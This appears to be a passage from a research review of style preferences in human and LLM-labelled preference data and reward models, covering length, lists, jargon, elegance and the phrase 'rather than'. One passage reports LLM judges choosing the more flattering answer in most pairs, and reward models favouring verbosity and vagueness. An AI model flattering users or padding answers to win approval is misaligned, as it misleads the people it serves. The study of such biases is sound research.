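None of the 160 feature descriptions across the seven datasets mentions elegance, but this doesn't show that people don't care about it. The researchers told GPT-5 to describe concrete attributes objectively and ruled out "is helpful" as too vague, so "is elegant" would presumably have failed too. They had also removed mathematics and code, where people often talk about elegance. And they computed the features from the answers alone, although you can't judge whether an approach suits a task without seeing the prompt.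 The lists barely cover plainness either. The closest feature is informal or slang language, which raised a Reddit comment's win rate by 7 points, but slang can be hard to read.

A dataset can reveal a preference only if the replies in its pairs differ in the relevant way. The replies in PRISM came from 21 language models, so they varied a lot in style and tone. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies with deliberately different values. Their style was more uniform, so choices between them were less likely to reveal a taste for elegance.

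### Raters of chatbots and readers of Reddit

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, used a different method to find features. GPT-4o compared texts from a dataset and proposed features that distinguished one from the others. A second language model then selected the features that best helped it predict the original texts. To study preferences, the researchers applied this method to 1,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from SHP, and kept 50 features for each dataset. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a linear model used the ratings to predict which answers people chose, with about 68% accuracy on both datasets.

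These are some of the features with the largest coefficients. A positive number means that answers with more of the feature tended to win.

| HH-RLHF | Coefficient | SHP (Reddit) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational content | 0.283 | Surprise or unexpectedness | 0.217 |
| Clear, distinct sections | 0.206 | Minimal detail and context | −0.172 |
| Detailed explanations and examples | 0.197 | Longer and more detailed | 0.170 |
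| Polite acknowledgment | 0.187 | Playful and whimsical tone | 0.159 |
| Parallel structure for clarity | 0.087 | More direct style | 0.144 |

Both groups rewarded detail. Anthropic's raters also favoured answers that resemble a well-organised lesson, while Reddit users favoured surprise, playfulness and directness. Movva and colleagues likewise found that informality and jokes did better on Reddit than in HH-RLHF. These differences may reflect what each group judged as well as its tastes, because language models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF and people wrote the comments in SHP. Jokes may have done worse in HH-RLHF partly because early chatbots wrote poor ones.

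Bravansky and colleagues describe no control for length, so "clear, distinct sections" may owe part of its 0.206 coefficient to the fact that answers with sections tend to be longer. That might be why Movva and colleagues, who did control for length, found no formatting feature in the same dataset. "Minimal detail" and "longer and more detailed" are also near opposites. A linear model that includes both splits the effect of detail between them, so neither coefficient alone measures how much readers value detail.

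Simple averages suggest that length itself mattered little in HH-RLHF. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that chosen texts averaged 2.87 words longer than rejected ones, or 16 characters in texts that averaged about 950. Most pairs differed very little in length, so raters had few chances to show a preference for long or short answers. The number of politeness markers had effectively no correlation with being chosen (−0.007).

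The last result seems to conflict with the coefficient of 0.187 for polite acknowledgment. Oprea and Bâra counted polite expressions, whereas GPT-4 judged whether an answer acknowledged the user politely, so the two may have measured different things. Oprea and Bâra also report that 72–73% of both chosen and rejected answers were refusals. That is implausibly high for a dataset in which most replies try to help, so their method for detecting refusals probably flagged many ordinary answers. The difference in length is more reliable because it comes from simple counting.

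### Separating style from strength in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses a similar regression to rank language models. The basic version is a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a single strength for each language model from visitors' votes. A language model that attracts votes with long, heavily formatted replies gets a higher strength, even if its content is no better.

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, added style to the equation. The first version covered the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. In simplified form:

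log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + Σ (weight × difference in each style feature)

The regression estimates the style weights and the models' strengths together from the same votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that. The remaining difference in strength is 0.16, so A would win only 54% of votes if the answers were equal in length. When the weight on length is positive, the adjustment lowers wordy models in the ranking and raises terse ones.

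The project, under its newer name LMArena, later added a control for sentiment after users noticed that recent models sounded more emotional than their predecessors. The data-labelling company Scale AI has a rival ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Loading time has nothing to do with the text, but impatient visitors may rate a model lower for a slow reply.

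Style remains a good predictor of Arena votes. In *chatbot arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u analyzed about 98,000 votes using 11 basic features, including word count, sentence length, a readability formula, formatting, and scores for flattery and hedging. A regression on these features reached an AUC of 0.656. AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena data, which takes the conversation's text as input, reached 0.716. The blog post is unreviewed and the two analyses used different selections of votes, so the comparison is rough. Still, the regression achieved a large part of the reward model's improvement over chance without any information about the subject of the conversation.

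The adjustment can underrate a model if length and formatting are part of what makes its answers good. Suppose model A writes longer answers because it covers cases that model B omits. If visitors vote for A because of those extra cases, the regression will attribute some of that advantage to length and subtract it from A's strength. The adjusted ranking is useful for comparing models as if they wrote in similar styles, but it can't establish which model's style serves readers better.

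### How much of the data comes from language models

The share of human labels varies widely across these datasets, though developers often describe them as human preferences. People made the choices in HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote. The Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o to judge the answers in the Tulu 3 mixture. In one edition of the Skywork collection, about 17% of the pairs have human labels.

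When an LLM judge labels preference data, its own preferences can affect the labels. In 2023, Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer judges may behave differently. But older datasets still contain GPT-4's labels, and developers still train on some of them.

Tulu 3 shows how hard it is to detect a judge's taste in the labels. Short, minimal responses lost 34 points even with length held fixed. That could reflect a strong preference for elaboration, but many of those responses may have been failures that a human rater would also have rejected. The largest positive effect in the dataset was 43 points for "coherent, fluent language", so some of the answers must have been incoherent. Isolating the judge's taste would require collecting human and LLM choices on the same pairs.

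Language models also influence the analyses. Bravansky and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate how educational or direct each answer was. If GPT-4 tends to rate long answers as more educational, the coefficient for educational content will include some of the effect of length, even when people chose all the preferred answers.

### What reward models memorise from their datasets

The regressions describe people's choices, but a reward model may learn something else from them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested this by training the same reward model on 25 overlapping portions of a dataset. Each pair of answers was included in 20 of these runs and left out of the other five. If the model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning when it has trained on the pair, and 40% when it hasn't, the 50-point difference measures how much it memorised the pair.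 They did this for PRISM and Community Alignment, then used 84 features of each answer, along with information about the raters and conversations, to predict these differences.

In PRISM, the most important predictor was which language model had written the answers. The reward model's input did not include the names, but it could identify some models by their style, and it learned to favour those that raters usually liked. It did much worse on unseen pairs in which raters had rejected an answer from a popular model, and it had to memorise such exceptions to get them right. When both answers came from the same model, this cue was useless, and the reward model fitted even its training pairs less well.

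If the models that raters liked in PRISM shared some verbal habits, a reward model could learn to favor those habits just because the well-liked models had them. An answer in an unfamiliar style could then score lower for reasons unrelated to its clarity or elegance.

In Community Alignment, one model wrote every candidate answer, so authorship couldn't matter, but information about the raters was an important predictor. The reward model did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics of conversation. Almost everyone in the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, designed to include more people with less education, so either education or something else about that wave could explain the result. Differences in taste are one possible explanation,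 since Movva and colleagues found in the same dataset that the preference between prose and lists varied with education.

Much of what the reward models memorise also comes from easy pairs, where the rater strongly preferred one answer. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, because an ideal model would handle obvious comparisons by general rules and memorise the difficult ones. This could be a particular problem for elegance, because raters will often only slightly prefer one of two answers that differ mainly in how neatly they make the same point.

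The reward models relied too heavily on simple cues, including length, when judging unseen pairs. Most of the experiments used a small network with about a billion parameters. A reduced version of the experiments on a larger network from the same family led to the same conclusions, but the study doesn't establish how the largest reward models behave.

### Why these patterns may not be preferences

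Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features in their results can predict choices without influencing them. Their clearest example is from Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. The raters were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. One user asked for outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand. Another asked for help building a website and got advice about renewable-energy hosting. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still mark down sustainability when a user asks about it.

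The same doubt applies to the results on formatting. Prose may have lost in Community Alignment partly because many users wanted plans or itineraries, which work better as lists. In Chatbot Arena, the models that used more headings and bold type may also have been more capable. A regression can control for what the analyst measures, but content quality is the hardest thing to measure and the most likely to affect both an answer's form and its chance of winning.

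For HelpSteer2, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2024, raters scored each answer's verbosity and complexity separately from its helpfulness. Analysts can use these scores to compare answers that raters found equally helpful but not equally wordy, which they can't do when raters only choose between two answers. However, the same rater gives all of an answer's scores, and an answer that seems helpful may also seem less wordy than it is.

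## Rewriting one feature at a time to see what raises the score

An experiment can separate a feature from whatever tends to accompany it more fully than a regression on existing choices can. A researcher takes one answer, produces a second version that differs in a single feature, such as length, and scores both with the reward model. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. If their scores differ, the feature must be responsible, provided that nothing else changed, which is hard to ensure.

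### Why researchers rewrite an answer twice

Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to make other changes too. A model asked to make a film review more positive may also correct its spelling. The difference in score between the rewrite and the original would then reflect both changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each answer twice. The first rewrite changes the feature and the second changes it back. They then compare the two rewrites and set the original aside. Both rewrites have been through the same language model, so both should contain its corrections. For an answer that starts without the feature, the estimated effect is

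effect = score(rewrite with the feature) − score(that rewrite, rewritten without the feature)

and the researchers average this over many answers.

The researchers tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it without the opening vowel but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the new version scored −5.6. Judging by these two versions alone, starting with a vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel and kept the correct spelling. It also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

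The method's mathematical guarantee requires two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature. Spelling corrections fit both assumptions well. Length fits less well, because a language model has to add facts or padding to lengthen an answer and remove something to shorten it. Those changes depend on the direction, so they don't cancel. Elegance would fit even less well, since making a proof more elegant often means finding a different argument. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for the quality of a rewrite, so researchers have to read the rewrites and judge for themselves.

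Reber and colleagues applied this method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than they got by comparing the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model that the company NCSOFT designed to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a bias towards length. The new model improved on length less than it first appeared to, and the correction may have led it to penalise complexity.

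### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to study five features, and summarised the results with two rates. The skew rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher:

skew = (1/N) · Σ 1[score with feature > score without]

Here N is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A reward model that was indifferent to the feature would have a skew of about 50%. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the majority of human raters:

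miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |1[model favours feature] − 1[majority favours feature]|

The ideal skew depends on what people choose. If people pick the version with a list in 90% of pairs, a reward model that makes the same choices will have a skew of 90% and a miscalibration of zero. But a matching skew doesn't guarantee low miscalibration, because the model could favour lists as often as people do but in different pairs.

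Skew also doesn't measure the size of the difference. A reward model would have a skew of 100% whether it always scored lists 0.01 points higher or 5 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would be expected to choose the list 50.2% of the time in the first case and 99.3% in the second. Size matters in reinforcement learning because a larger gap pushes the policy harder toward the higher-scoring response. The average effect that Reber and colleagues estimate does include size, although a few very large differences can dominate it.

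### Five features in four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The questions for vagueness were about language processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a poor one.

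GPT-4o wrote the answers and both rewrites. Three people then judged each pair and could declare a tie. The judges were online participants in the US and UK for four of the features, and the researchers themselves for vagueness, which required specialist knowledge. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four open reward models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork collection.

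The table gives averages over the four reward models. The last column is calculated from the paper's agreement rates, which exclude ties and three-way splits.

| Feature | People chose it | Reward models scored it higher | Miscalibration | Unanimous human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | about 15% | 40 of 95 |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | at most 44% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% | 29 of 91 |
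| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often than people | about 41% | 19 of 85 |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% | over 50% | 56 of 98 |

The 44% figure for length is an upper limit implied by the paper's other results. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same test on three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The judges also chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models have since replaced all three and may judge differently.

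The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by people and by a reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but the difference in sign is more informative, because people leaned slightly against these features while the model leaned towards them.

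### What the skew rates show about brevity and plainness

The reward models' 89.5% skew towards structure is the most striking figure in the table. People preferred the structured version just as often, and the reward models agreed with them on most pairs. The models had learned what raters like rather than distorting it, but this doesn't show whether lists serve readers well.

People and reward models leaned in opposite directions on length, but only weakly. The human majority chose the longer version in 30 of 89 pairs. Only 14 of the 89 votes (16%) were unanimous, whereas three people choosing at random between two answers would agree 25% of the time. Raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, so they weren't necessarily guessing. But their majority verdict on any single pair is unreliable, so a reward model could disagree with many of these verdicts without being a poor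 judge of quality.

The length pairs may also differ in other ways. In the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds information about jogging, cycling, exercising for at least 30 minutes a day and lowering cortisol levels, and its language is wordier and more technical. The researchers had told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is close to impossible. So the 60.1% skew reflects a mixture of length, detail and denser wording. It also agrees fairly well with Reber and colleagues' finding that length has a modest effect, because 60% isn't far above indifference.

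The jargon results are more informative about plainness. GPT-4o wrote one version full of technical terms and another in words a non-expert could easily understand. People chose the plain version in nearly four fifths of pairs. The reward models chose it in just over half, so they didn't strongly favor jargon, but they hadn't learned people's clear preference for plain words. Their choices also matched people's no better than chance. A model that picked the jargon version in a random 47.5% of pairs would have disagreed with the majority about 48.5% of the time, and the actual models disagreed slightly more often. The raters were members of the general public. Specialists might have chosen the technical version more often, particularly since GPT-4o was instructed to write it for them.

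None of the five features is elegance. An answer could be short, plain and free of lists and still be clumsy.

The instruction for removing structure printed in the appendix is identical to the one for removing flattery. If the researchers had used it, many of the versions labelled unstructured would have kept their lists. The strong and consistent preference for the structured versions suggests that the pairs did differ in structure and that the error is only in the printed text.

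### Whether the training data caused the mismatch

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. Besides the 65.5% preference for lists described earlier, they found that when only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models exaggerate mild imbalances like these.

The explanation only partly fits the results. For jargon, the reward models favoured the technical version in 47.5% of the counterfactual pairs, less often than the training labels did, so they didn't exaggerate a preference in the labels. For structure, they favoured the more structured version in well over 65.5% of pairs, but so did the people who judged the same pairs. Structure probably had more influence on both sets of judgments when the two answers had similar content.

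Most of the training labels also didn't come from people. Liu and colleagues list 7,221 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 and 6,709 from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, so human judgements of general helpfulness make up less than 9% of the collection. The weak preference for jargon in the training data may therefore come from the automatic labellers, and the reward models may have learned it accurately, in which case the mismatch with people would have arisen before training. To test this, someone would have to train the same network twice on the same pairs, once with human labels and once with automatic ones.

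The Skywork collection includes pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset meant to counter several biases, including the tendency to judge longer answers as better. The reward models showed the 60.1% skew even after training on those pairs.

### Repairing a reward model with rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Each new pair ranks the original chosen answer above the altered one. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained each reward model a little further on them. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary Chatbot Arena examples.

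Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. This table shows the changes in percentage points, which differed a lot between features.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
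| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon are the only features for which miscalibration fell by an amount that chance is unlikely to explain. The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so penalising those features moved the models away from people's choices.

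After the repair, the models preferred the longer answer less often, closing more than half the gap with the human rate. But they were little better at recognising when people wanted the longer answer, and disagreed with them almost as often as before. The repaired models also favoured jargon in about 22% of pairs, almost exactly as often as people did, yet still disagreed with the majority on at least a third of pairs. A rule that always picked the plainer version would have disagreed with the majority on only 20.9%.

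In every new pair, the losing answer contains the feature, so a reward model can fit all the pairs by lowering the score whenever the feature appears. To learn when a technical term is worth its difficulty, the model would also need pairs in which the technical version is the better answer.

### "Rather than" in scientific papers

Length and lists are easy to name in advance, but the habit of defining something by contrast with what it isn't, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", is subtler. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines this construction in papers on natural language processing. It can make writing more precise, but when no reader was considering the alternative, it only adds words, which is close to the opposite of elegance. The researchers asked people about annoyance and didn't ask them to rate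 elegance.

They compared 4,744 papers from 2019, before AI assistance was common, with 1,821 from 2026. The phrase "rather than" appeared 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.993 times in 2026, about seven times as often. The average paper used it less than once in 2019 and eight times in 2026. The related form "X, not Y" also became much more common. But "instead of", which often means the same as "rather than", became rarer, so authors weren't just drawing more contrasts of every kind.

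To see whether language models could be responsible, the researchers had several models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real papers. GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" no more often than authors did in 2019. GPT-6-sol used it about twice per 1,000 words, and three recent Claude models used it between 0.7 and 1.2 times per 1,000 words. Zamaraeva and colleagues had used Claude to help draft their paper, and removed ten uses of the phrase that it had introduced.

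Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing the source of each. One found 11.5% of the random sample from 2026 annoying, compared with 1.6% of the uses from 2019. The other found 8.3% annoying in the 2026 sample and none from 2019. Of the 116 uses from 2026 that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both. Both annotators were authors who expected to dislike the recent uses. Blind labelling reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because recent papers can be recognisable from their subject.

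Annoying uses tended to praise one option and disparage the other. GPT-6-sol rated how favourably each sentence presented its two options, on a scale from −2 to +2. For the first annotator, the two ratings differed by an average of 2.2 points in annoying uses and 0.9 in legitimate ones. For the second, the averages were 1.6 and 0.9. Both annotators also objected more often to disavowals, in which writers decline to make a stronger claim about their own work. In a separate set of real papers and papers by GPT models, the first annotator found 52% of disavowals annoying, compared with 9% of other uses. For the second, the figures were 21% and 5%.

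### Whether people's choices reward the phrase

Zamaraeva and colleagues next looked for the phrase in four preference datasets. In each dataset, they estimated how a construction's presence changes the odds that an answer is chosen, with length held fixed. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

| Construction | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
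|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not only … but | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

If two answers were otherwise equally likely to win, an odds ratio of 1.24 would give the one containing "rather than" a 55% chance, and 1.37 would give it 58%. These advantages are small, and people favored the phrase more than the LLM judges did. But the analysis controls only for length, so raters may have chosen these answers for their careful comparisons, which are likely to contain "rather than". The higher figures for nearly every contrast form in HelpSteer3 fit that explanation.

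Instructions can also change how often a language model uses such phrases. For each answer, UltraFeedback randomly assigned the model writing it a principle, such as honesty or helpfulness. Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only … but" by 32%. Because the assignment was random, the instruction must have caused these changes. All the models date from 2023, and the effect on "rather than" is small.

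### Scoring a sentence with and without the clause

To isolate the effect of the phrase itself, the researchers used counterfactual pairs. They took 424 sentences from real papers, 90 of them from 2019, and scored each in three versions: the original, one with the "rather than" clause deleted, and one with that clause replaced by another of the same length that draws no contrast. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replacement clauses. The third version controls for length by showing how much a reward model raises the score for extra words of any kind in that position.

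The scores come from four reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, and reports that the resulting models resist style biases well. Each table entry gives the average difference in score, then the share of sentences for which the difference was positive.

| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Neutral clause minus deleted | Original minus neutral clause |
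|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 (89%) | 0.62 (76%) | 0.26 (71%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 (84%) | 0.54 (73%) | 0.29 (67%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 (89%) | 0.91 (75%) | 0.63 (71%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 (76%) | 1.33 (64%) | 1.13 (70%) |

All four models usually scored the sentence higher with the clause than without it. A neutral clause of the same length produced between 54% and 70% of that increase, so more than half of it came from having any clause there. This is evidence against the idea that the models reward brevity, although a deleted clause may have contained information the sentence needed.

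The last column shows how much the original clause raised the score beyond the effect of its length. Tone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-6-sol rated the sentiment of the three versions as nearly the same, and the original clause kept its advantage over the neutral clause for every model when the researchers held sentiment fixed. Among the sentences from 2019, the advantage was clear for only two of the four models.

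A skew rate doesn't show how large the differences are. In the same column, the rates are almost identical, at 67% to 71%, while the average differences range from 0.26 to 1.13. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, the higher-scoring response has a 56% chance of being chosen at a gap of 0.26 and a 76% chance at a gap of 1.13. In the first column, the Llama model even has the largest average difference and the lowest share of positive differences.

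These differences don't show that reward models favor contrast itself. Each original clause was written to fit its paper's argument, whereas Claude wrote each neutral clause to fill a gap of a given length. A reward model might score the original higher because its clause fits the sentence better. Double rewriting would help, since both versions would then come from the same writer. Testing several neutral clauses for each sentence would also help separate the effect of form from that of content. The scores come from a single family of reward models, which judged isolated sentences from scientific papers, a task unlike ordinary conversation.

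The researchers also didn't ask people to choose between the three versions, so the experiment yields no miscalibration rate. The closest substitute is the annoyance labels. With clause length held fixed, three of the four reward models gave more credit to clauses that annoyed the first annotator than to those the annotator found legitimate. The extra credit ranged from 0.26 to 1.69 across the four. The second annotator's labels showed no reliable difference.

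### Why choices between pairs may miss the cost of repetition

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the phrase spread as a side effect of training on pairwise preferences. In a single answer, a disavowal can seem careful and honest, so it helps the answer slightly. The harm appears only when a reader sees it again and again, which a comparison of two answers can't measure.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. At the 2026 rate, a 400-word answer would contain 0.4 uses on average, so a rater comparing two such answers would often see one use or none. But if a paper has eight uses and each has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.885⁸, or 62%. Many papers have fewer than eight, and the researchers estimate that about half of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy a given annotator.

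A standard reward model, like the rater, scores one answer at a time, with no record of what the policy has written elsewhere. If a phrase adds 0.3 to the score of one answer, it may add a similar amount to the next thousand, and reinforcement learning will favour using it in all of them. The same problem would affect many devices that readers admire when they are rare, such as a striking metaphor or a one-line conclusion. Judging whether a writer uses them with restraint requires seeing a lot of that writer's work, so developers could ask raters to compare whole papers, or sets of twenty answers from each of two models.

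The evidence that irritation grows with repetition is weaker. One annotator felt increasingly annoyed while labelling, but labelled uses as annoying at the same rate throughout. Neither annotator was more likely to find a "rather than" annoying when another appeared in the surrounding sentences. The other annotator did object more often in papers that used the phrase heavily, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. So far, the main measured harm of repetition is that it gives readers more chances to meet a bad use.

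The most direct test gave evidence against the conjecture. The Allen Institute for AI has published its Tülu 3 8B model at three stages of training: after imitating example answers, after training on preference pairs, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If preference training introduced the phrase, the phrase should become more common at the second stage. In papers written from 2019 titles and abstracts, it appeared 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04 times per 1,000 words at the three stages. In those based on 2026 papers, the rates were 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21.

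This result rules out the simplest version of the conjecture, in which any preference training produces the habit. It is weaker evidence against other versions, because each stage produced fewer than 30 uses in about 100 first drafts, and the drafts were far shorter than the researchers had requested. The Tülu 3 preference data also favored the phrase only slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.09, so a large increase would have been surprising. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from the preference data and training objectives of commercial models, which use the phrase much more. Those data are private, so testing the idea would take a model that has the habit and a fully documented training history.

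If the conjecture is right, correcting the phrase alone may not help much. When GPT-6-sol revised the papers it had based on 2026 abstracts, its use of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. A reward model that learned to penalise one of these forms could still reward the other.

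## How reward models compare with expert judges of writing and code

Telling an annoying "rather than" from a useful one required trained annotators, and even they often disagreed. Many questions of style, like this one, can't be settled by any single feature, so researchers can't test a reward model on them by adding or removing one. Instead, they can collect pairs of correct outputs, ask trained judges which output in each pair is better, and count how often the reward model agrees. A model that guesses will agree half the time.

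### Choosing between two competent texts

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test with 1,200 pairs of responses in English and 600 in Chinese, covering 51 kinds of writing from poems and fan fiction to slogans and product manuals. Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, a language model expanded the outlines into full prompts, and the instructors checked them. Twenty language models, most from 2025, then each wrote five responses to every prompt. Software removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

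Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest after eight hours of training. Their scale ran from 0 for incoherent or irrelevant text, through 1 for formulaic and 2 for competent but predictable, to 3 for creative writing fit to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart. These rules discard close calls, so the remaining pairs should be fairly easy to judge for anyone who shares the annotators' taste.

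The reward models mostly found them hard.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
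| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7% across both languages. Fourteen LLM judges, all since replaced by newer models, averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors, and that judging quality may require a model to write out its reasoning first.

### How much of the result depends on a few models

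The evidence that written reasoning helps comes largely from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. All three generative models write out their reasoning, but the other two scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and RM-Mistral-7B matched the better of them without any reasoning. Something else must account for much of the 19-point gap between RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B and the next-best generative model, possibly the language models they started from or their training data, but the experiment doesn't separate these. Reasoning didn't reliably help the LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, reached only 48.1% in English, while the best judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% without a reasoning mode.

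*UniCreative* (2026) reports a much smaller advantage for generative models. Its own generative model, which critiques two pieces of creative writing before choosing between them, agreed with the reference preferences 80.7% of the time. The best discriminative models, the family that includes scalar models, agreed about 78% of the time.

The low average for scalar models is also less reliable than it looks. AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, so its difficulty with poems and advertisements is weak evidence about models trained on general preferences. Its English results are also identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in nine of ten published figures, including the average and the spread across genres, and the tenth differs by one point. Two models of different sizes from different companies would very rarely match so closely, so one row is probably a copying error.

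The Skywork-Gemma model's Chinese result is also open to some doubt. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), a study of reward models for code, tested a version of the same model and found that it picked the correct program over a faulty one only 56.7% of the time. Most other general-purpose models did so around 80% of the time. A technical fault in running the model could explain the near-chance results in both studies.

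RM-Mistral-7B agrees with experts modestly but reliably. It scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, more than eight standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Ying and colleagues' description of the scalar results as statistically indistinguishable from chance therefore doesn't hold for this model.

The paper also reports that accuracy varies widely between genres, which it attributes to brittle rules that each work for one genre. Some of this variation is probably noise. AceMath-7B's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, the lowest figure for any reward model, corresponds to two correct answers out of 11, and nearly every other score for that genre is also a multiple of one eleventh. A model that guessed at random would score this low or lower about 3% of the time, and the paper tested 21 models on several genres this small.

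The low scores on English scripts are harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50% on the same 23 or so pairs. The judges seem to share a preference that the annotators lacked. The two groups may have applied different standards, since the annotators' guidelines for scripts covered stage directions, props and sound effects, while the judges' instructions covered creativity, style and emotional resonance.

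### Length and flair in the expert labels

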